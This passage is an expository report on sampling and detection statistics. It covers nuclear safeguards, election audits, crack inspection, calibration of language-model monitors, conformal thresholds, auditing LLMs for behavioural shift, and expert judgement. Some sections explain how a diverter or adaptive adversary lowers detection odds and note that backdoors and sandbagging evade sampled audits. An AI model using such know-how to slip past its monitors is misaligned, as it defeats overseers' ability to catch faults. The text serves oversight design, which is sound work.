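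Inspectors often draw a fixed number n from N items instead, without putting any back. The exact chance is then 1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that avoid all k bad items. For 50 records out of 1,000, 20 of them bad, the exact chance is 64.5%, compared with 64.2% from the simple formula. For 5 records out of 100, again with 20 bad, the exact chance is 68%. The simple formula never gives too high a chance, so it is safe for planning.

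| Bad items | Inspecting 1% | Inspecting 5% | Inspecting 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Random inspection gives poor protection when one altered record is enough to do the harm. Inspecting 5% of records misses that record 95% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires inspecting 95% of records. A small risk of discovery may still deter an operator who has a lot to lose, but estimating how much requires a judgement about the operator, because random selection determines only the chance of detection.

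The formula also shows that if 59 or more records were bad, a 5% inspection would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of them. If the inspection finds no bad records, the owner can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 59 are bad. Unlike the test team, she does not have to assume that faults occur independently, because the independence comes from the random draw.

The same method gives a guarantee about an AI model's predictions. Suppose a model answers questions that a slow, expensive process could answer correctly. After each answer, a random number generator determines whether the operator checks it with the slow process, with a 5% chance of a check. The checked answers are then a random sample of all the model's answers in use. If there are 10,000 answers and the checks find no errors, fewer than 59 of the answers are wrong, at 95% confidence. The model is more likely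 to do well on questions that resemble its training data, but the guarantee comes from the random checks and holds even without that resemblance.

These checks use the same statistics as ordinary validation, in which developers test a model on data they held back from training. But the checks sample the questions the model answers in use, whereas a result on held-back data depends on the transport assumption. The guarantee weakens if the operator replaces the slow process with a person who judges whether the model's justification is convincing, because it then depends on the assumption that convincing answers are correct. The guarantee also limits only how many answers are wrong, not how bad the errors are. If one of the 10,000 answers is disastrously wrong and the rest are correct, the checks will miss it 95% of the time.

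### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its planning starts from the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

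Inspectors group similar items into strata. If a stratum has N items that each contain an amount x, a diverter who wants an amount M must falsify at least D = M/x of them, rounded up. The inspectors decide what chance β of missing him they will accept, and verify

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

items, again rounded up. This is the sampling formula solved for the sample size.

If a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter needs eight cans to have enough for a weapon. Inspectors have to verify 17 cans for a 50% chance of detection, which the glossary uses as an example for checking fresh fuel, and 51 for a 90% chance. If each can held 8 kg, one would be enough for a weapon, and inspectors would have to verify 100 cans for a 50% chance and 180 for a 90% chance. The formula is a slight approximation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*,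 found that the exact sample size is the same or up to three items smaller in all cases relevant to safeguards. For the 1 kg cans, the exact number for a 90% chance is 50.

The formula also assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines this assumption. If four of the 200 cans held 2 kg each, a diverter could take just those four. The chance that a sample of 17 includes at least one of them is 30%, not 50%.

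If inspectors always recognize a tampered item when they check it, a diverter has the best chance of avoiding detection by emptying as few items as possible. When measurements are imperfect, taking a little from many items may be safer for the diverter. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA therefore calculates the detection probability across the range of options and reports the lowest, so inspectors don't have to judge which option a diverter is likely to choose.

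A diverter can also lower his risk of detection by taking material from several strata, as Bevill and colleagues show with a hypothetical but realistic enrichment plant. The plant has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors measure 44 of them. To take a full significant quantity, 75 kg, from this stratum alone, he must falsify at least two cylinders, and the chance that inspectors measure at least one of two emptied cylinders is 17%. But he can instead empty one cylinder almost completely, at a risk of 8.8%, and take the remaining fifth of a significant quantity from depleted uranium elsewhere in the plant, at a risk of 2.6%. His total risk is then 11.2%. Detection probabilities calculated separately for each stratum can therefore overstate the chance of detecting a diversion spread across the plant.

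### Risk-limiting election audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) describes the audit as a test of the null hypothesis that the reported winner did not win. Officials confirm the result only if they can reject that hypothesis.

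*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a version that needs only a pencil and paper. Suppose the reported winner has 60% of the valid votes. The auditors start with T = 1 and draw ballots one at a time. They multiply T by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. If T rises above 9.9, they stop and confirm the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots. If the first fourteen ballots were all for the winner, T would reach 10.15 and the audit would end.

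T behaves like a gambler's stake, of a kind that lets an auditor check the evidence after every observation. The two factors average 1 in a tied race and less than 1 if the reported winner lost. In either case, the chance that T ever reaches 9.9 is about 10% at most, which is the audit's risk limit. When the reported result is correct, the audit takes an average of 120 ballots if the winner actually received 60% of the vote, 480 at 55% and 3,860 at 52%.

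The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many ballots an audit needs to check. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's victory there. So few are enough because a wrong outcome in a large election requires a large number of wrong ballots. In a comparison audit, auditors check each ballot they draw against the machine's record of that ballot. Suppose a candidate leads by 500 votes out of 10,000 ballots. Switching one vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so if the candidate did not really win, the machine must have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5%. A sample of 91 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 96, slightly more, because it also allows for harmless errors.

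In November 2026 Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a Senate race that James Talarico won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). Because one misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, that result could be wrong only if machines had misread roughly 600,000 ballots. In a comparison audit, 50 random ballots would include at least one of those about 95% of the time.

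Recounting a fixed percentage of ballots gives no such assurance. Pennsylvania also requires every county to recount 2% of its ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer. A county with 1,000 ballots would recount 20. If a local candidate leads by two points there, ten misread ballots could have produced the lead, and the sample has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, whether the cause is a software bug or fraud. Lindeman and Stark note that people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. The risk limit holds even if no one knows how often reported outcomes are wrong, but one needs that rate to calculate the chance of a wrong final result. If 1 in 100 reported outcomes were wrong, audits with a 10% risk limit would leave at most 1 in 1,000 uncorrected.

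The risk limit depends on a reliable paper trail. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) defines a correct outcome as the one that a full manual count of the paper trail would show, and adds that an audit generally cannot detect an unreliable trail. If someone has swapped the ballots, the auditors will confirm the wrong winner. Officials therefore need a separate compliance audit to look for positive evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Without it, Lindeman and Stark write, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". They prefer ballots that voters marked by hand to printouts from voting machines, because voters may not read a printout. Random sampling doesn't give the probability that the paper trail is reliable. The risk limit is therefore a conditional guarantee, a proven limit on the probability of error that holds if certain assumptions do.

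### What random selection does not supply

An inspector can sample only the items on her list. In the early 1990s, undeclared nuclear material was discovered in several states whose declared material the IAEA was already inspecting. Sampling more of the declared items would not have revealed it. The IAEA responded with a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gave the agency additional powers.

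For elections, the list is the ballot manifest, which gives the number of ballots in each batch. If the batch sizes are wrong by about as much as the winner's margin, the risk limit may no longer hold (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*). Taking the sizes from the voting machines would mean trusting the equipment under audit, so careful officials count every batch by hand. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states this can take 95% to 99% of the total audit time. They propose weighing the stacks to get rough sizes, using these to rule out gross errors in the machines' figures, and then counting a random sample of batches. In their model, this would make a comparison audit in California about 438 times faster at a 3% margin. They include the method's own chance of error in the risk limit.

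The items must also be in the state they were in before anyone knew about the inspection. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Even a properly random sample will then consist of items that someone has prepared for the inspection. Seals and cameras make such concealment harder, but assessing how well they work requires testing and judgement.

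Finally, a discovery has to come early enough to be useful. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium in 3 to 12 months. A 90% chance of detection at a yearly inspection would therefore be of little use for plutonium metal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the agency's advisers treated detection time as a separate goal from detection probability. Pennsylvania's counties had to finish their 2026 audit by 19 November, four days before the deadline for certifying the results. A timely audit also needs people who will act on it. Cris Feldman, an election lawyer, told Houston Public Media that he did not expect the Texas audit to change the outcome, and that it mattered more whether office holders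 would respect its findings.

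## Measured performance of detectors and automated monitors

The formula for random inspection assumes that an inspector recognises every bad record she opens. In practice she will miss some, and so will an instrument or AI model used in her place. Testers can measure the miss rate by presenting known faults and counting how many the detector finds. Engineers who look for cracks in metal have done this since at least the early 1970s, and most of their methods also apply to other detectors.

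### Probability-of-detection curves

Non-destructive testing means examining a part without damaging it, for instance with X-rays, ultrasound or electric currents induced in the metal (eddy currents). The chance of finding a crack depends heavily on its size. A probability-of-detection curve, POD(a), gives the chance of finding a randomly chosen crack of size a. To fit one, testers have inspectors examine specimens with cracks of known sizes. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on aircraft structures, gives the form that the US Air Force generally uses:

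POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1.28) = 90%. Inspectors find half of the cracks of size e^μ and 90% of the cracks of size e^(μ + 1.28σ), a size engineers call a90. The parameter σ determines how gradually the curve rises. Because μ and σ are estimates, a90 is too, and AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* defines the more cautious a90/95 as the upper 95% confidence limit on a90. Designers then assume that a part contains a crack the inspection missed, and have to show that the part will survive anyway.

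Some inspections record only whether the inspector found the crack. Others record the strength of a signal and count anything above a threshold as a crack, which lets testers derive the curve from the scatter of the signals. If the logarithm of the signal from a crack of size a is B0 + B1 ln a plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, then a threshold of t gives μ = (ln t − B0)/B1 and σ = s/B1. Lowering the threshold moves the curve towards smaller cracks. In AFGROW's example, a threshold of 165 gives a 90% chance of finding a crack 0.013 inches deep. Testers can check the assumptions about the error against their data only within the range of crack sizes they tested, and AFGROW urges extreme caution about extrapolating beyond it.

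### Why 29 hits out of 29

A simpler test uses cracks of a single size. An inspector with a true hit rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9^29) of finding all 29 cracks in a set of 29. Finding all 29 therefore shows a hit rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. With 28 cracks the chance is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. This is the zero-failure bound again, with a miss rate of 10%. To show the same hit rate at the same confidence, an inspector who misses one crack needs 45 hits out of 46, and one who misses five needs 98 out of 103.

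AFGROW lists several objections to the rule. It gives no information about other crack sizes, and it hardly separates good inspectors from excellent ones. An inspector who finds 97.6% of such cracks will fail about half the time, and one who never misses can still claim only 90%. An inspector who misses one of 29 must be tested on at least 17 more cracks, which may not exist. Adding cracks also weakens the guarantee, because the decision to add them depends on the result so far. If this second chance is allowed, an inspector with a true hit rate of 90% will pass 7.2% of the time, not 5%.

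A 90% hit rate is also modest compared with civil aviation's safety targets. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that an inspection with this hit rate may contribute only one factor of ten towards a failure probability of 10^-9 per flight hour. A second inspection contributes another factor of ten only if its misses are independent of the first inspection's misses.

Some of NASA's standard crack sizes look like measurements but came from engineering judgement. Certified inspectors may claim to find cracks of these sizes without taking a test of their own. Engineers believed that 95% of inspectors could meet the 90% hit rate, at 95% confidence, for each listed size. In *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) traced the sizes to a 1973 study. Some came from that study's analysis, while others came from undocumented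 judgement or unnamed data. When Parker and colleagues reanalysed the old results, they estimated that between 17% and 95% of inspectors would meet the standard, depending on the method and the shape of the crack. The only estimate to reach 95% did so by accident, because a square root was miscalculated in 1973. The 17% estimate is uncertain because it is based on four inspectors.

Parker and colleagues know of no failure traced to these sizes. That is reassuring about the spacecraft, but it is weak evidence that inspectors can reliably find cracks of these sizes, because there may have been few dangerous cracks to miss. NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) quotes William Prosser, who led the work, as saying that the sizes are still conservative, though less so than engineers had thought.

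### Thresholds, false alarms and base rates

A detector's hit rate is the share of real faults that set it off, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound items that do. Lowering the alarm threshold tends to raise both. A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, because an inspector who reports a crack at every spot has a hit rate of 100%.

Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, describe a test that covers both hit rate and false alarm rate. Testers measure the signals from at least ten cracks of the target size and take at least 40 measurements of uncracked metal. They use the crack signals to calculate the highest threshold that still gives a 90% hit rate, and the other measurements to calculate the lowest threshold that keeps the false alarm rate to 1%, both at 95% confidence. Any threshold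 between the two meets both requirements. If the second is higher than the first, no threshold does, and the testers must reduce the noise, accept more false alarms or settle for finding only larger cracks. The test needs only ten cracks instead of 29 because it assumes that the signals follow a normal distribution. Ten measurements can hardly confirm that assumption, so testers must support it with physics or larger sets of earlier data.

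Even a very low false alarm rate can leave most alarms false if real faults are rare. If a share b of all items are faulty, and the detector has hit rate d and false alarm rate q, the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)q).

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied base-rate reasoning to software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He assumed 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches both intrusions gives about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore the alarms in that case. The hit rate has much less effect on the share of alarms that are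 real. At the lower false alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions reduces that share from 67% to 58%.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, and for misbehaviour by AI systems there is rarely anything better. An overseer can estimate what fraction of alarms are real without a base rate by investigating a random sample of them. To find out what the monitor missed, she must also check a random sample of the items that raised no alarm, or plant faults and see whether the monitor finds them.

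### Random inspection with an imperfect detector

Suppose now that the gas alarm's owner inspects each record with probability f, and that she or her software recognises a bad record with probability d. A given bad record then leads to a discovery with probability fd. If misses are independent, the chance of discovering at least one of k bad records is

1 − (1 − fd)^k.

With 20 bad records, a 5% inspection rate and a hit rate of 60%, the probability of catching at least one bad record is 46%, compared with 64% for an inspector who never misses.

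Misses may not be independent, however. The software might always recognise 60% of the kinds of falsification and never recognise the other 40%. If the operator used one kind for all 20 records, and each kind is equally likely, the software can recognise either all of them or none, so the chance of discovery is 60% of 64%, or 38%. Inspecting more records helps less than the formula suggests, since even inspecting all of them gives only a 60% chance. An operator who knows which kinds the software misses can reduce the chance to zero. If he doesn't know and spreads the 20 records evenly over all kinds, 12 are recognisable and the chance is 46% again.

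The owner knows the inspection rate f exactly because it is a design probability, but the hit rate d is measured and so has a confidence interval. If testers plant 100 faults and the software finds 60, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for d is 50% to 70%. Because the chance of discovery rises with d, the owner can put both ends of that interval into the formula to get a 95% interval for the chance of discovery, which is 40% to 51%. With 18 finds in 30 trials, the interval would be 34% to 55%. If a detector has found all 29 of 29 planted faults, the chance of discovery is at least 60%, at 95% confidence.

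These intervals account only for chance variation in the trials. They assume that misses are independent and that the planted faults are as hard to recognise as real ones. If all 100 planted faults came from three templates, the test shows how the software handles only three kinds of fault, and testers would do better to report the hit rate for each kind.

### A language model's stated suspicion

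Developers now also use language models as monitors. Such a model may read a maintenance log and report that it is 90% sure somebody falsified the log. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that training on text teaches a model how people talk when they feel sure, but not how often they are right. Without a record of outcomes, the 90% is a stated judgement, but it can still be useful. To set an alarm threshold, the overseer only needs falsified logs to score higher than genuine ones.

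To turn scores into probabilities, she needs labelled logs, whose true state she knows. She groups them by score and counts how many in each group are false. If 20 of the 40 logs that scored about 90% were false, a score of 90% should count as 50%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 66%. When there are too few labelled logs for this, she can use temperature scaling, which fits a single number T and raises the odds to the power 1/T, keeping the scores in the same order. With T = 2, a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, becomes 81%.

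Base rates also matter, because labelled sets usually contain a far higher proportion of faults than real use does. Suppose half of the test logs were false, and a given score correctly meant an 80% chance that a log was false. If only 1 log in 1,000 is false in use, the same score means a chance of about 0.4%. The overseer can correct for this if she knows the base rate in use, and if false logs score much as they did in the tests.

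Recent studies have compared models' stated confidence with how often they are right, though mostly on exam-like questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis they had registered in advance. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones. When predicting a person's age at death to within one year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was 10%.

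In one part of the study, which resembles monitoring, the models judged answers that someone else had supplied, about half of them deliberately false. They tended to overestimate the probability that the answers were correct. A monitor with that bias would pass too many faulty outputs. If the pattern for hard questions also applies to monitoring, the monitor's confidence will be least reliable on well-hidden faults.

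ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer at 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what random guessing with an honest 25% would earn. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. But no calibrated model can be expected to score worse than that, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration. It was also one of the newer models in the study.

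Training may improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to models stating only a narrow range of confidence levels. It proposes teaching a model a wider range, based on the model's own repeated attempts at each question, before further training. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains fairly accurate information about whether they are right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Steering the stated number towards the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. All these results concern questions with known answers, so an overseer who wants to know how often a monitor is right when it states 90% confidence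 still has to test that monitor on cases like her own.

### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the scores are not probabilities. Suppose the overseer has 99 logs that she knows to be false, each with a score from the monitor. She sets the alarm threshold at the tenth-lowest score. If a new false log is of the same sort as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it ranks in the bottom ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. In general, with n labelled cases and a tolerated miss probability α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

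The method is more often applied to questions with several possible answers. The analyst takes 99 questions with known answers, records the implausibility score the model assigned to each correct answer, and notes the 90th lowest score. For a new question, she keeps every answer whose score is no higher than that. The resulting set will contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but its sets will be too large to be much use.

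The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 99 logs that the overseer might have collected. For the set she has, the miss rate may be higher, and there is about a 6% chance that it exceeds 15%. To be 95% confident that her threshold catches at least 90% of false logs, she should set it at the fifth lowest score. With only 29 logs, she would have to set it at the lowest score, which is equivalent to the 29-of-29 rule. The guarantee also averages over kinds of fault, so a monitor can meet it while missing most faults of a rare kind.

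Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that come in degrees. Say that each log may contain several false entries, and the loss for a log is the share of them that the monitor misses, from 0 to 1. As the threshold falls, the loss can only fall or stay the same. The overseer chooses the highest threshold at which

(total loss on the n labelled logs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 is added to cover the worst case, in which the monitor misses everything in the next log. With 99 logs and α = 10%, the total loss must be at most 9. The expected loss on the next log is then at most 10%, again on average over labelled sets.

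Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that the labelled cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The assumption fails when the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose that 90% of the labelled faults were easy to detect and the monitor misses 5% of these, while the other 10% were hard and it misses 55% of those. Overall it misses 10%. If half of next year's faults are hard, the same monitor will miss 30%.

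An adaptive adversary does more damage because he selects cases that score low. If he can try 20 versions in private and each has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, the probability that at least one escapes is 88%. The labelled cases were not selected this way, so their scores are a poor guide to the scores of the cases he chooses.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that auditors monitor AI systems statistically throughout their use, partly because inputs drift and correct labels may arrive late or never. It mentions conformal methods for auditing fairness when cases are not independent draws from one source. However, it sets out a research programme and reports no measured performance for safety monitors. Labelling a random sample of recent cases would help the overseer keep up with gradual drift, but would not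 protect against a new trick that first appears after the sample is taken.

### Tests for behavioural change

Koshti and colleagues report that crack inspectors have not always performed as well in the field as in tests. They recommend recording signals from metal presumed sound and from calibration blocks with known flaws, and comparing them over time with signals from the original test. A change suggests that the hit rate measured in that test may no longer apply.

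Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do something similar for AI models. The auditor sends the same prompts to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network then bets on the difference between the two sets of scores, learning from earlier prompts. The test is anytime-valid, meaning that the limit on its false alarm probability, which Richter and colleagues set at 5%, holds however long the auditor continues. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes.

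Richter and colleagues trained three small open models further to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected a change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%. The test needed only about 100 prompts to detect a large difference in translation quality.

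The guarantee limits only false alarms, so the test can still miss changes. In theory it will eventually detect any change that the betting network can learn to recognise, but an audit has a finite number of prompts. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for isolated changes, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger). If a change affects 1 prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including an affected one. The auditor also needs a program that can score the behaviour of interest. Such programs exist for toxicity, but Richter and colleagues consider it an open problem to measure deception or deliberate underperformance in tests from a model's responses alone.

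## When expert judgement counts as calibrated

An overseer can check how accurate a monitor's 90% is by grouping its past scores and counting how many logs in each group were false. The same method works for people. Suppose the engineer at the gas plant writes down 150 claims, such as "this valve will pass its next inspection", gives each a probability, and later notes which were true. Grouping the claims by stated probability and counting the true ones in each group gives a calibration table.

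| Stated probability | Claims | Proved true | Share true | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 39 | 78% | 0.186 |
| 70% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 0.218 |
| 50% | 50 | 26 | 52% | 0.250 |

The expert's 70% and 50% claims came true about as often as she said they would. Of the 50 claims she made with 90% confidence, about 45 should have come true, but only 39 did.

### Testing the gap and scoring the record

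If each of those 50 claims independently had a 90% chance of being true, 39 or fewer would be true only 0.9% of the time. This group looks the worst of three, and a gap this large could have arisen by chance in any of them, but tripling 0.9% still gives less than 3%. She is probably overconfident, but by how much is less clear, because the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for her true rate runs from 64% to 88%.

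If she had made only ten such claims and eight had come true, the record would have shown very little, because a perfectly calibrated person does that badly or worse 26% of the time. The claims also have to be independent. If they had come in ten batches of five, with the claims in each batch all true or all false together, as might happen with valves from the same delivery, a perfectly calibrated person would have a 7% chance of a shortfall at least as large as hers.

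Averaging the squared errors over all 150 claims gives her a Brier score of 0.218. The Brier score is a proper score, which means that she gets the best expected result by stating what she really believes. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims that proved true, here 0.005. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of 66%, here 0.011. It is higher when she separates likely claims from unlikely ones, and this improves her score. Uncertainty is 0.66 × 0.34, or 0.224, and depends only on the questions. Somebody who said 66% every time would have had no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.224, almost as good as hers, but their answers would not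 have helped anyone decide which valve to inspect.

Brier scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because of the uncertainty term. On similar questions, they can distinguish more accurate forecasters from less accurate ones fairly well. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives averages of 0.166 for superforecasters, whom researchers select for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 0.259 for regular forecasters. The second figure is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Combining forecasts across people lowered the scores to 0.146 and 0.195 respectively.

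### When feedback produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that how confident an expert feels does not indicate whether the conditions hold.

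The engineer probably meets these conditions for valves, which she inspects every month, but she doesn't meet them for explosions, which she may never see. Her warnings can also prevent feedback. If she gives a pipe a 30% chance of bursting and the owner replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have burst.

People can improve their calibration when feedback is available. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that calibration training can bring large, measurable gains in a short time. Differences in accuracy between people also seem to last. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* cites growing evidence that forecasters with an accurate record tend to stay accurate. Reputation is a poor substitute for such a record. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades testing experts, writes in the magazine *Resources*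 that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

Experts who estimate a quantity usually give a range, and the ranges tend to be much too narrow. In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it about 40% of the time, and still missed it about 20% of the time after the students had seen their results and tried again. Professionals answering questions from their own field also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 studies conducted from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

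### Cooke's classical model

That figure comes from studies that used Cooke's own method, the classical model. It tests each expert before anyone relies on their judgement, and gives more weight to those who perform better. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say it treats experts as statistical hypotheses.

Alongside the questions that matter, the organiser asks seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser does or soon will. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) gives the usual number as about ten, all from the experts' field. At the gas plant, one might ask at what pressure a certain make of valve burst in an unpublished test. For each question, the expert typically gives three numbers that he thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%,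 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The statistical accuracy score measures how well the answers fit those shares. If p is the share a bin should catch and s is the share it did catch, the organiser calculates

2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four bins,

where N is the number of seed questions. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert whose bins catch 1, 4, 4 and 1 of ten true answers scores 0.83. One whose ranges are too narrow, and whose bins catch 3, 2, 2 and 3, scores 0.002.

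An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so a second score, for information, rewards narrower ones. It is the sum of p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole plausible span that each bin covers. Suppose the bursting pressure could be anything from 0 to 100 bar. An expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 for information, and one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane explain that the two scores are multiplied to give an overall score, which determines the expert's weight. The organiser may give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. Statistical accuracy usually determines who gets the most weight because it varies between experts by factors of hundreds. If the well-calibrated expert above had an information score of 0.5 and the overconfident one 1.5, the overconfident one would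 still get less than 1% of the weight. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

### Does performance weighting work?

Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies and found that performance weights did better in all but one. This is weak evidence, because the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the results. Ideally, the panels would be scored on the questions of interest, but the answers to those rarely become known.

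The usual substitute is to set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts at this by other researchers. Leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight when the panel is tested on it. Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions, and performance weighting then had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weighting doing better in at least 26 studies would be about 0.1%.

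Performance weighting got its higher combined score by giving narrower ranges, though. On the held-out questions, it was about twice as informative as equal weighting but less statistically accurate. Someone writing a safety case might reasonably prefer equal weights, because they care more about not being surprised than about a precise estimate.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the data to 530 experts and 580 seed questions and looked at single best estimates. Compared with a plain average of the experts' medians, the median of the performance-weighted distribution improved the estimates by 65%, and the median of an equally weighted distribution improved them by 46%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness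 of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, suggests that this is because errors in experts' point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so their averages may not converge however many experts one adds.

*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment: Do Good Things Come to Those Who Weight?* (2015) argues that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Ten seed questions are a small test. If the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across an expert's four bins, he has missed with four of his ten 90% ranges. A calibrated expert would miss with four or more only 1.3% of the time, yet the chi-squared approximation gives this expert a score of 0.10.

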